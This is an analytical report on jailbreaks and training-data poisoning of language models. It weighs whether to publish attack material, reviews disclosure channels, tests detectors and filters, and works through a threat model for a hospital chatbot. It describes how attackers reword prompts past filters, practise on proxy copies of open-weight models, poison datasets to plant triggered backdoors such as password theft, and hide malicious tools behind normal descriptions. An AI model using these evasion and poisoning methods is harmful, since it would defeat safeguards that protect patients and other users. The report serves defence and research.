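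The lack of confirmed cases would be reassuring if investigators had a good chance of finding them. They do have a good chance of finding malicious files, because these contain code that a scanner can recognise and often an address that the file contacts, and several companies make money by finding them. Even so, two malicious models stayed on the largest hub for eight months.

A poisoned model leaves much less evidence. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) reports that the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agent experiments never appeared in response to ordinary requests. Normal use would therefore not have revealed it. Poison without a trigger is more visible but looks like an ordinary mistake. If a model recommends a bad product or writes insecure code, its user will probably blame the model rather than suspect poisoning, since models did both long before anyone tried to poison them.

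Outsiders usually can't investigate further because they don't have the training data. The developer has the data, but may not know what to search for and has little to gain from announcing a discovery. Hershkovitz describes audits of finished models as expensive and likely to miss small distortions. These limits affect how much weight company statements deserve. After the July breach, Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). That statement is useful because it concerns a recent intrusion that the company investigated closely. A similar statement about a web-scale training set would be much less useful, because nobody could have checked most of the data.

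Many people are also willing to try to poison AI models. Website owners already feed bad data to crawlers, and by August 2026 there was an open movement to corrupt commercial models, which TechRadar covered in *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. Anything they published this autumn may not have had time to take effect.

The lack of reports is still weak evidence that crude, large-scale poisoning is uncommon. If somebody had made a popular chatbot produce gibberish or praise one company in every answer, millions of users could have noticed. Criminals also have an easier option, which is to upload malicious files that can start stealing passwords the same day. This reasoning applies less to a government that wants a hidden weakness in place before a crisis, since it could wait and would have no reason to use the backdoor until then.

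## The dispute over publishing attack material

Much of what defenders know about jailbreaks and poisoned data comes from researchers who built attacks and published the results, and attackers can read the same papers. MITRE's *Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis* describes adversaries who choose a target, look up research on models of that type, and then search for working code. MITRE's *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations* names three software libraries, built for research, that adversaries could use in attacks. FAR.AI drew mostly on published material to make the jailbreaks that defeated Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that attackers could use the same material to defeat models.

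Researchers disagree about how much attack material to release. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on AI agents that carry out hacking, a related field with the same problem. Half of the papers came with code or prompts. Preprints were more likely to include them than peer-reviewed papers (68% against 40%), although the difference could be due to chance. When researchers withheld their material, the review found no other concrete precaution in their papers.

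### The case for publishing

Other people can properly check an attack only if they can run it. Shen and colleagues released their jailbreak collection, so Piet and colleagues were able to examine it and find that most of its entries were not universal jailbreaks.

Open release can also correct inflated claims. *VisInject* (2026) tested images altered to make a model produce content chosen by the attacker. This worked about 0.2% of the time on four small open-weight models, far less than earlier success rates had suggested. The researchers released the images and code because they thought such an unreliable attack was of little use to criminals.

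Another argument for releasing attack code is that withholding it hurts defenders more than attackers. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) argues that malicious attackers will always find time to rebuild an attack from its description, while defenders are short of time and need the code. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that automates some of this rebuilding by turning jailbreak papers into working programs, and acknowledges that this may make misuse easier. If such systems work well, publishing a method while withholding the code gives little protection. That could be a reason to release the code too, or to withhold more of the method.

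Publicity also gives developers a reason to act and examples for training detectors. OpenAI's November 2023 update blocked famous jailbreaks slightly more thoroughly than obscure ones, as one would expect if publicity leads to fixes.

### The case for withholding

A finished prompt is useful to people who could not have written it. Gleave cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks for help with weapons. A research paper on how jailbreaks work would probably help them less than a prompt they could copy. Attack tools are likewise useful to people who could not have built them. FAR.AI's low cost estimates apply only to an attacker who already has its software, so releasing similar tools brings the real cost closer to those estimates.

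Publication also cannot be undone, and nobody can patch the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. If Figueroa is right about DeepSeek's R1, a public prompt library can even weaken a model built after the library was posted.

Developers can also train their models on published examples, but this may teach a model to recognise those examples without making it better at resisting new ones. The safeguard that OpenAI apparently added to GPT-3.5 in November 2023 had a similar weakness.

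Some researchers take a middle course. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes the general strategies that worked but withholds the exact prompts, which other researchers can request. The team did not notify the companies because the strategies were already well known. For *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026), the researchers informed OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in January 2026. They also offered others a database of attack features and prompt templates, although disclosure was still under way when they submitted the paper.

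### What MLCommons keeps private

The most detailed release rules come from MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI. Its October 2026 benchmark, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), applied known jailbreaks to 264 harmful requests and tested them on eight open-weight models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% with one.

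MLCommons publishes each model's overall grade, the scoring rules and the measured error rates. It withholds the exact prompts, reusable templates, code, detailed settings and the names of the attacks within each broad category. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence under controlled conditions. So far, a member organisation has reviewed the attack code under this arrangement, which is less independent than a review by an outsider.

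Nobody can take back a published result, so the team judged every release by the worst harm it could realistically cause. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results averaged over all the models. It examined child sexual exploitation just as closely, but child-safety experts said that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons plans to publish these results once it can give reliable margins of error, which it can't yet do because its scoring software still makes too many mistakes.

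Since all the jailbreaks came from existing work, keeping them secret probably protects the test more than the public. An attacker can find the originals elsewhere, though a list of which ones work on which model would save a lot of effort. But developers could use the exact prompts to raise their models' scores. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without. Maple and colleagues think these models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, but they also consider genuine robustness, confusion and scoring errors possible.

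### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Someone who decides not to publish still has to find a company that will accept a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI companies up to August 2025. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting security flaws and only 18% mentioned AI-specific ones. Those that did were much more willing to hear about poisoned data than about jailbreaks:

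| Type of flaw | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Instructions that hijack a model (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |

Google's reasons were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. The first reason makes sense if the purpose of a security programme is to protect customers from each other, but it does not account for people outside the session whom the user could harm with a jailbroken model's help.

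Anthropic and OpenAI run bug bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now pays up to $35,000 for one that works on dangerous biological questions. The company sets the amount using an internal rubric. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in Anthropic's case covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed.

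When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026, it opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that handles security reports for others. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but researchers don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they agree on a date with Anthropic. Gleave attributes this openness to government pressure after the Fable 5 dispute. Another possible reason is that developers consider details of biological jailbreaks more dangerous to release, but that wouldn't explain permanent silence about a jailbreak that no longer works.

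Researchers outside these programmes can struggle to get an answer. The team behind *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again in May, before the HackerOne channel existed, and received no meaningful feedback. They then emailed individual Anthropic researchers, one of whom replied. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the report on.

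### The proposal for a clearinghouse

Gleave's co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, had a similar experience with SpaceXAI. In October 2025 he reported a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Gleave has personal contacts at most of the large developers and finds that these companies do listen, but they dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetable and do not guarantee a fix. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that some companies also worry about liability, because a record of a reported danger could later help someone sue them.

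They want developers to accept reports all year round, publish their grading rubrics, and have an independent expert hear appeals. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could inform governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Developers would also routinely share jailbreak data with each other.

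For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would check who is submitting a report, rate the jailbreak and notify every affected developer at once. After a limited period for repairs, it would help the researcher publish and would pay them a bounty from a fund supplied by the developers. It would also publish how long each model's developer took to fix reported jailbreaks, so delays would be visible even without a binding deadline.

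No developer seems to have replied to the article directly. Google had already said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave and Barton-Cooper respond that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both may be right, since a developer can block one class quickly and still keep facing new ones.

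A more practical objection is the work of sorting through reports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute support these programmes but warn about that work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. About a quarter of regular chatbot users in the UK have tried to get past a refusal, so even if very few of them sent in a report, the useful ones could be hard to find.

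CNAS would give more of this role to the US government, including authorising public disclosure. The two proposals differ most when a developer is slow. The clearinghouse would eventually let the researcher publish, while under the CNAS plan officials would decide whether to allow publication.

### How far the software model applies

Both proposals borrow from coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for software flaws. A researcher tells the software's maker about a flaw privately, gives it time to release a fix, and then publishes. The researcher may publish even if the maker does nothing, which encourages the maker to act quickly. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* recommends giving 60 to 90 days' notice for attacks on language models. AI developers already follow this practice for flaws they find in other people's products. For example, Anthropic (2026) notifies the maintainers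 of open-source software about flaws that Claude discovers and publishes the details on a set timetable.

The practice works well for flaws in the software around a model. *XOXO* (2025) reported an attack on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and the researchers' later tests suggested that GitHub had fixed the flaw. US government testers found a way to take control of ChatGPT Agent sessions, partly through conventional software flaws, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to Burges Salmon.

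A jailbreak may have no complete fix. The developer can retrain the model or adjust a filter, but an attacker may get through again by rewording the prompt, as happened with GPT-3.5. A stricter filter also blocks legitimate requests. A disclosure deadline is therefore harder to justify, because the developer may have only a partial fix when it passes. Publication also does less to protect the people at risk than it does for software flaws. Users who learn of a software flaw can install an update or stop using the program, but the target of a phishing campaign can do nothing about a jailbreak in somebody else's chatbot.

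Another problem is that a universal jailbreak may work on several developers' models, and fixing one model leaves the others exposed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Recipients don't normally pass reports on to other companies, so the researcher has to fill in a different form for each one.

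Longpre and colleagues built a free tool that can send one report to many recipients, including CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated software disclosure since 1988. CERT/CC's experts would review a report and contact the affected companies where necessary, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that when the tool launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Even if every developer joined, the tool would not help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

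### Whether publication changes what attackers do

No study seems to have measured how publishing a jailbreak or a poisoning method affects real criminals, so both sides argue mostly from plausible assumptions. The closest evidence comes from *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed 563,349 attack records from the game Tensor Trust. Players guarded a virtual bank account by writing instructions for a language model, and other players tried to break in by sending text that would override those instructions. Each player could read every attack on their own account and see whether it had worked.

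Within a week, players reused 10% of the attacks that had broken their own defences. They used only 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating at the same time but had never reached them. Texts that players had received before first using them made up 8.9% of the attacks analysed but 23.2% of the successful break-ins.

Seeing the attacks also seems to have helped defenders. Account owners returned within a week after only 27% of break-ins. Of those who did, 78% changed their defence and 45% used the attack on someone else. After a player changed their defence, the success rate of similar attacks against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players.

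Nearly all the reuse came from people who were already attacking others. Only six players used a received text in their first attack, but only 77 had received an attack before making their first. Because newcomers had few chances to learn this way in the game, the low count is weak evidence that publication mainly helps existing attackers.

Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools could describe an attack without giving the full text, or show the text only after the owner has changed the defence. A description alone may reveal more than it appears to. Players rarely copied attacks that had almost worked, but they were about as likely to later use variants of them as variants of successful attacks.

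Tensor Trust can't settle whether researchers should publish attack material, because it rewarded players for attacking, used models from 2023 and showed each attack only to its target. Research on software is closer to the question. Chen and colleagues cite studies showing that publishing a vulnerability changes how attacks spread between organisations. According to The Next Web, the security company VulnCheck logged 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 and found that exploitation had not followed the surge in AI-assisted discoveries.

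No comparable public count exists for jailbreaks, but the large developers could produce one. They could search their logs for a published prompt and its close variants, and compare how often people used them before and after publication. They would still miss anyone who used the prompt on a private copy of an open-weight model.

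## Tests of defences against prepared attacks

Companies can also use published jailbreaks to train a detector, a separate and usually smaller model that checks prompts before they reach the chatbot. Updating a detector is much quicker and cheaper than retraining the chatbot. But attackers keep changing their prompts, so a detector trained on old jailbreaks may miss newer ones.

### How fast a detector goes out of date

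Piet and colleagues measured this using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers simulated 3,000 of the jailbreaks from the votes on JailbreakChat, and the other 900 were the universal jailbreaks they had picked from Shen and colleagues' collection. They paired nearly every jailbreak with a different harmful question so that the detector couldn't succeed by memorising questions.

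A stricter detector misses fewer jailbreaks but flags more harmless prompts. To compare detectors fairly, the researchers held the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts flagged, at 1% or 0.1% and counted how many jailbreaks each detector caught.

Researchers first trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then tried retraining it every week in two ways. In one, people labelled all the new prompts correctly. In the other, called self-training, the previous week's detector labelled them, and its mistakes stayed in the training data.

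| How the researchers trained the detector | Jailbreaks caught at 1% false positives | Jailbreaks caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%, and using human labels did not improve on this. Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector could still identify most of the new prompts and label them correctly to train the next week's detector.

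Self-training worked less well when the researchers began with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month. The self-trained detector then caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than a detector that they never retrained. Retraining the self-trained detector monthly lowered the figure to 96.7%. A company that wants to spend less on labelling should therefore cut later batches rather than the first.

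The detector would probably score below 99.7% against skilled attackers. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks used only 76 different texts, so after the detector had seen a text once, it was mostly recognising copies. This is realistic for people who copy prompts from a website, but not for an attacker who writes their own. The study also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or try to evade it, and it left out jailbreaks spread over several messages.

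The self-trained detector did much worse on prompts from two automated attack methods that were absent from the training data. Of the prompts that got a harmful answer, it caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other.

For such cases, the researchers had a second system, called active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does rather than how it is worded. When the chatbot gives a harmful answer, the software separates the harmful question from the rest of the prompt and replaces it with ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the prompt is probably a universal jailbreak. Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two new methods, and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. Because it starts only after a harmful answer, it can't prevent the first use of a jailbreak, but it can find examples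 to train the detector.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes watching the whole stream of attacks instead of single prompts. Its detector raises an alarm when the stream no longer resembles attacks from known sources, so that staff can investigate and update the filters.

### False alarms in real traffic

About one prompt in six in Piet and colleagues' data was a jailbreak, far more than a real service would probably see. Suppose the rate were one in 1,000. Out of a million prompts, a detector that catches 99.8% of jailbreaks with a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 998 and wrongly flag about 9,990, so only one flagged prompt in eleven would be a jailbreak. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, about half of the flagged prompts would be jailbreaks.

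Keeping the false-alarm rate that low is harder with real users' prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity. They set each detector to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a tidy, specially written dataset, then gave it harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on which of four models it was protecting.

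Adjusting the detectors on real prompts reduced false alarms, but it also revealed that some detectors with high overall scores missed most examples of a particular type of jailbreak. The usual score, AUROC, averages a detector's performance over every possible setting, including those that would block too many customers for anyone to use.

Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the examples that the detectors used for comparison, and found that improving detection of one type of jailbreak could make detection of others worse. A defender who adds a new jailbreak to a detector's examples should therefore retest the detector on older ones.

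### Learning from one example

Weekly retraining relies on a steady supply of attacks to learn from. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender could learn from one successful prompt for each of six types of jailbreak. A language model tried to write 1,000 similar prompts per type, with different harmful requests, and the researchers used these to train or adjust five kinds of defence.

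The best of the five was an existing input filter fine-tuned on the new prompts. Averaged over GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, it reduced the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same types by 99.6%, and of altered versions it had not been trained on by 93.6%. It blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before fine-tuning. Most of the benefit came from the generated prompts. Without them, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with them.

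These results support Gleave and Barton-Cooper's argument that developers can do something useful with a reported jailbreak. They have limits, some of which Peng and colleagues point out. The defence works only if the provider notices the first success and the harm done before the update is tolerable. If one answer could help someone build a weapon, even a fast update comes too late. The researchers also prepared the altered versions in advance, so the tests don't show how the filter would do against someone studying it and trying to beat it.

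There is now some evidence from a working product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated the safety filter of Sangfor, a Chinese security company, since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 training samples, check them and retrain the filter. Half the samples are harmless, and many of these imitate the style or subject of the attack so that the filter doesn't learn to block everything that resembles it.

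An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, while the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over, about twice Sangfor's earlier pace of three or four a month. Sangfor's employees helped write the study. The times give little indication of how long a jailbreak circulates before anyone notices it. To learn of new techniques, the company still relies on staff who read security forums and recent papers, test the product and listen to customers.

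Attackers may also be able to influence a filter that learns from their prompts. *Rapid Poison* (2026) attacked the rapid-response method that Anthropic and others use, and found that poisoning 1% of the training samples could make a filter block up to 100% of the harmless prompts an attacker chose, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks. Self-training may have a similar weakness, since nobody checks the labels.

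### Matching words and matching meaning

The simplest filter looks for known phrases. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes this as almost instant and precise on known attacks, but brittle when an attacker rephrases them. The filter compares characters, so it can miss a prompt that means the same as a known attack but shares no words with it. Attackers can reword a prompt automatically, as Shen and colleagues did with their blocked jailbreaks.

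Peng and colleagues' experiment included a filter of this kind, with patterns written by a language model. After one example of each type of jailbreak, it cut the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same types more than 15-fold. When the researchers altered the attacks, it lost much more of its effect than the fine-tuned filter did.

An obvious improvement is to compare texts by meaning. Software can turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) uses embeddings to search a store of known jailbreaks, and it detected every attack built on two famous templates. Such attacks are the easiest to detect because the templates don't change. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier based on embeddings also did noticeably worse on altered attacks. The fine-tuned filter, a full language model trained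 on many variations of each attack, generalised best.

Some attacks contain no suspicious text for a scanner to match. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner that looks for suspicious phrases in the descriptions of AI agents' tools. The scanner caught only 116 of 731 sessions with a malicious tool. Some descriptions reworded the malicious instructions. More importantly, 52 of the 82 malicious tools had normal descriptions and misbehaved only when they ran.

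A second system, which examined records of what the tools did on the computer, caught 602 of the 615 sessions that the scanner missed. The researchers built both this system and the malicious tools, so it might do less well against malicious tools made by others.

Developers can also train the chatbot itself to resist. Consistency training teaches a model to treat a request in the same way whether or not a jailbreak surrounds it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested a version of this that works on the model's internal activity. The researchers used fixed jailbreak templates and also an adaptive attacker, a model that they trained to write jailbreaks against each target. They trained a fresh attacker after adding the defence, so it could look for new weaknesses. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

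| Model | Fixed templates, before | Fixed templates, after | Adaptive attacker, before | Adaptive attacker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 100% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 88% | 33% |

Prompts from a library succeeded against the original GPT-OSS-20B 12% of the time, while the adaptive attacker succeeded 94% of the time. A developer who tested the model only with the library might have thought it fairly safe. Known jailbreaks are therefore better for training a defence than for proving that it works. The "after" figures are encouraging, but they also come from one kind of attacker, and these are small open-weight models.

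### Shared feeds of hostile prompts

Security companies have long exchanged lists of malicious files and web addresses, and some now exchange malicious prompts too. 0DIN, which belongs to Mozilla, sells a feed of jailbreaks that its researchers and bug-bounty participants have found and verified. Each entry records which models the jailbreak affects and how reliably it works, and may include rules for detecting it. These rules combine keywords, similarity of meaning and a language model's judgement. Because working prompts are also useful to attackers, 0DIN offers them only on its paid plans.

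A connector from the security company Filigran imports hostile prompts from a community collection into software that security teams already use. By default, it creates an indicator that matches the exact text of each prompt, so changing one word would defeat it. Some entries also come with a more flexible detection rule. The exact text could still be used as an example to train a better filter.

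Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which its members, the largest developers, privately exchange information about jailbreaks, data poisoning and other threats. They have since shared whole collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, and the Forum plans a trial with developers outside its membership. The Forum reports that sharing has helped members improve their safeguards, but gives no figures.

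Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), who work for the telecoms company Orange, want such feeds to also cover the AI supply chain and list signs of compromise at each stage. If one developer found a poisoned dataset or model, others could then protect themselves against it.

Neither 0DIN nor Filigran reports measurements of how much its service helps. The best reason to expect a benefit is indirect. If a single example is enough to train a useful filter, a company has an advantage when it receives a jailbreak before attackers try it on the company's systems. A feed can't help with jailbreaks that their owners keep secret.

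### Checking data and models before use

Several image datasets now include checksums, which are short codes calculated from files. Any change to a file changes its code, so the checksums block the expired-domain attack for anyone who checks them.

Checksums can't detect poison that was already in the data when somebody vetted it. They also can't show that the publisher is honest. A fake copy of a popular model can come with its own correct checksum, which proves only that the user has downloaded the fake intact. To rule out a fake, the user needs to get the checksum from the real developer or check the developer's digital signature.

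Provenance records list where each part of a dataset came from and who changed it. After a developer discovers poisoned data, these records can help show which models were trained on it, but they don't detect the poison. No experiment seems to have measured how much time they save or how much damage they prevent, and the poor records of most public datasets limit their use for now.

Filtering can remove some poisoned data before training, but the evidence is discouraging. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt web filters and found that they mostly selected text by its format, not by whether it was true. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

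The main protection for model files is a scanner that looks for malicious code. Hugging Face's scanner missed the two malicious models that ReversingLabs found in 2025. MITRE explains that the scanner had to read a file to the end, and the attackers had apparently corrupted these files to prevent this. Hugging Face has since fixed this weakness, but MITRE warns that the files' format is unsafe by design.

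### Repairing and testing a trained model

More training on clean data can sometimes undo the damage that poisoned data does to a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied models that were trained on incorrect answers about one subject and then misbehaved on many others. Fine-tuning one of them on correct health information for 35 steps reduced the rate of bad behaviour to 0.5%.

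That model had no trigger, so its bad behaviour was visible and ordinary good examples could correct it. Experiments by Souly, Hu and their colleagues showed that backdoors are harder to remove. A developer who retrains a suspect model without knowing the hidden behaviour has little assurance that it is gone.

Another option is to leave the poison in the model and block its effects. *MetaDefense* (2025) tests a defence that acts before and while the model writes an answer. On Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, the researchers combined a jailbreak with fine-tuning data of which up to 30% was poisoned. At 30%, 77.3% of attacks succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning but only 1.0% did with the defence, and the model did its normal task almost as well. The poison made only a modest difference, since 70.3% of attacks succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. The experiment is therefore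 better evidence that the defence blocks jailbreaks on a fine-tuned model than that it neutralises poison.

Testing a finished model for backdoors is the least developed of these defences. A tester can try suspicious inputs and compare the answers, but the number of possible triggers is practically unlimited. Clarke and colleagues found that even a close guess at the trigger may bring out only part of the behaviour.

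Monitoring a model's internal features may work better. In the persona study, broad misbehaviour appeared only once the incorrect share of the 6,000 training examples reached a threshold somewhere between 25% and 75%. But a feature linked to the misbehaviour was already active at 5%, when behavioural tests still detected none. A developer monitoring that feature would have had an early warning. However, the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had first studied misaligned models. The result also doesn't show that the method would find a backdoor when its trigger is absent.

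### What official guidance recommends

MITRE's catalogue lists a set of mitigations alongside the attack techniques. They are recommendations, and MITRE doesn't attach success rates to them or grade them for maturity as it does attacks. The evidence behind them is very uneven:

| MITRE's recommendation | Closest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filter prompts and answers, and keep updating the filters | Tests by Piet, Peng, Ming and their colleagues | Attackers who study the filter |
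| Limit how many requests a user can send | FAR.AI's searches, which needed thousands of requests | Attackers who prepare elsewhere |
| Verify checksums | Carlini and colleagues' demonstration of the attack | Data that was already poisoned |
| Remove poisoned training data | Tests of web filters on deliberately wrong text | Poison that looks like normal text |
| Record where data came from | Surveys showing that most records are missing | Any measured benefit |
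| Test models for backdoors | Experiments in which the researchers knew the trigger | Unknown triggers |

According to MITRE, request limits make searching for a jailbreak slower and more expensive, but may not stop an attack that needs few requests or one developed on an offline copy of a model. Attackers can also spread requests over many accounts or use stolen keys, so MITRE recommends watching for both.

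*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends using reliable sources, recording where data came from, verifying it with checksums and digitally signing approved changes. These measures help against the attacks that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated, but offer much less protection against false text that was on an ordinary web page from the start.

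NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies attacks and defences but does not test them. Its categories still help readers interpret test results, because they draw attention to what the attacker knew. Piet and colleagues assumed an attacker who did not know about the detector. In the consistency-training study, the attacker could practise against the finished defence, so a low success rate there is much stronger evidence that the defence works.

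## A threat model worked through for one system

Suppose a hospital group wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about symptoms, medicines and appointments. It downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 5,000 health questions and answers from a public dataset on a hub. Patients log in to the hospital's website to use the chatbot, which can look up their appointments and prescriptions. These choices are ordinary, and they expose the hospital group to both jailbreak prompts and poisoned data.

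### Why the hospital can't see the preparation

Nearly everything an attacker does before sending the first message happens on computers the hospital doesn't control. Someone can copy a jailbreak from Discord, buy one on Telegram or upload a dataset to a hub without leaving any record at the hospital.

Attackers can also practise on their own copy of the same open-weight model, a stand-in that MITRE calls a proxy model. The hospital's fine-tuned version is private, so the copy won't match it exactly, and some prompts that work on the copy will fail on the real chatbot. Because the hospital doesn't rent a closed model, it has no provider that might notice the practice attempts.

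MITRE recommends limiting what an organisation publishes about its models and data. The hospital should keep its fine-tuned parameters private and not announce which dataset it used. Hiding the name of the original model would probably help less, because an attacker may be able to identify the model from the chatbot's answers.

A quiet log is therefore weak evidence of safety, because it would look the same whether nobody was preparing an attack or somebody was preparing one carefully. The hospital has to assume that attackers have resources it has never seen. Taken too far, this assumption could justify almost any amount of spending. One reasonable limit is to assume that attackers have anything that is free or costs up to a few hundred dollars, and to ask for evidence before assuming anything more expensive.

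### What to protect, and from whom

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) analyse a similar healthcare system in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*. They start with what an attacker might want to do: interfere with treatment, leak patient records or make the system unavailable. From these goals, the hospital can list the advice, the records and the service as things to protect. The advice comes first because a wrong dose could kill someone, while an outage would mostly mean that patients go back to using the telephone.

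The hospital then describes three attackers. The first is a curious user, perhaps a patient who wants an answer the chatbot refuses to give. Jailbreak prompts are free, and about a quarter of regular chatbot users in the UK have tried to get past a refusal, so the hospital should expect many attempts. Curious users practise on the real chatbot, so the hospital can see their attempts. The main danger is that they will act on a bad answer.

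The second attacker is a criminal who pays for tools, typically $20 to $50 a month for an uncensored model. They don't need the hospital's chatbot to write phishing emails, because an uncensored copy of the same model will do that. A jailbreak is worth the trouble only for what the hospital has connected to the chatbot, above all the patient records. The most useful control is therefore limiting access rather than improving the filter. If the chatbot can open only the records the logged-in patient is allowed to see, even a perfect jailbreak reveals nothing about anyone else. MITRE recommends this rule for any AI agent that acts on a user's behalf.

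The third attacker is a saboteur who wants the chatbot to give bad advice and will wait months for it. An account on a hub is free. In experiments, fewer than 100 poisoned examples were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and about 1,000 were enough to make an agent steal passwords. Poisoned datasets have no published price, so the hospital can only estimate the cost from the work involved. The saboteur's biggest problem is guessing which dataset the hospital will use. Poisoning a popular one improves the odds, but more people might notice.

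The table sets out the finished threat model. The costs are rough, and the dates assume that the chatbot opens in January 2027.

| | Curious user | Paying criminal | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | An answer the chatbot refuses to give | Other patients' records | Bad medical advice for many patients |
| Available free | Public jailbreak prompts | The original model and uncensored versions of it | An account on the hub |
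| Available to buy | Nothing needed | A subscription or a rented server | Nothing needed |
| Has to build | Small changes to a prompt | A prompt that works on a private copy | Roughly 100 to 1,000 poisoned examples |
| Likely cost | A few minutes | $20 to $50 a month, or about $3 an hour for a server | Days of work, then months of waiting |
| Main ATLAS technique | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0115.000) |
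| First chance to notice | The first suspicious message | A new account or its first message | The hospital's download of the dataset |
| Main control | Filter messages, and block the account after ten suspicious ones until staff review it | Give the chatbot access only to the logged-in patient's records | Train only on a stored copy that clinicians have read |
| Main weakness of the control | New accounts and reworded prompts | Stolen patient logins | Poison that looks like good advice |
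| Person responsible | Head of patient services | Head of IT security | Chief medical officer |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or sooner if suspicious messages double in a week | Before the chatbot gets access to another system | Before each new round of fine-tuning |

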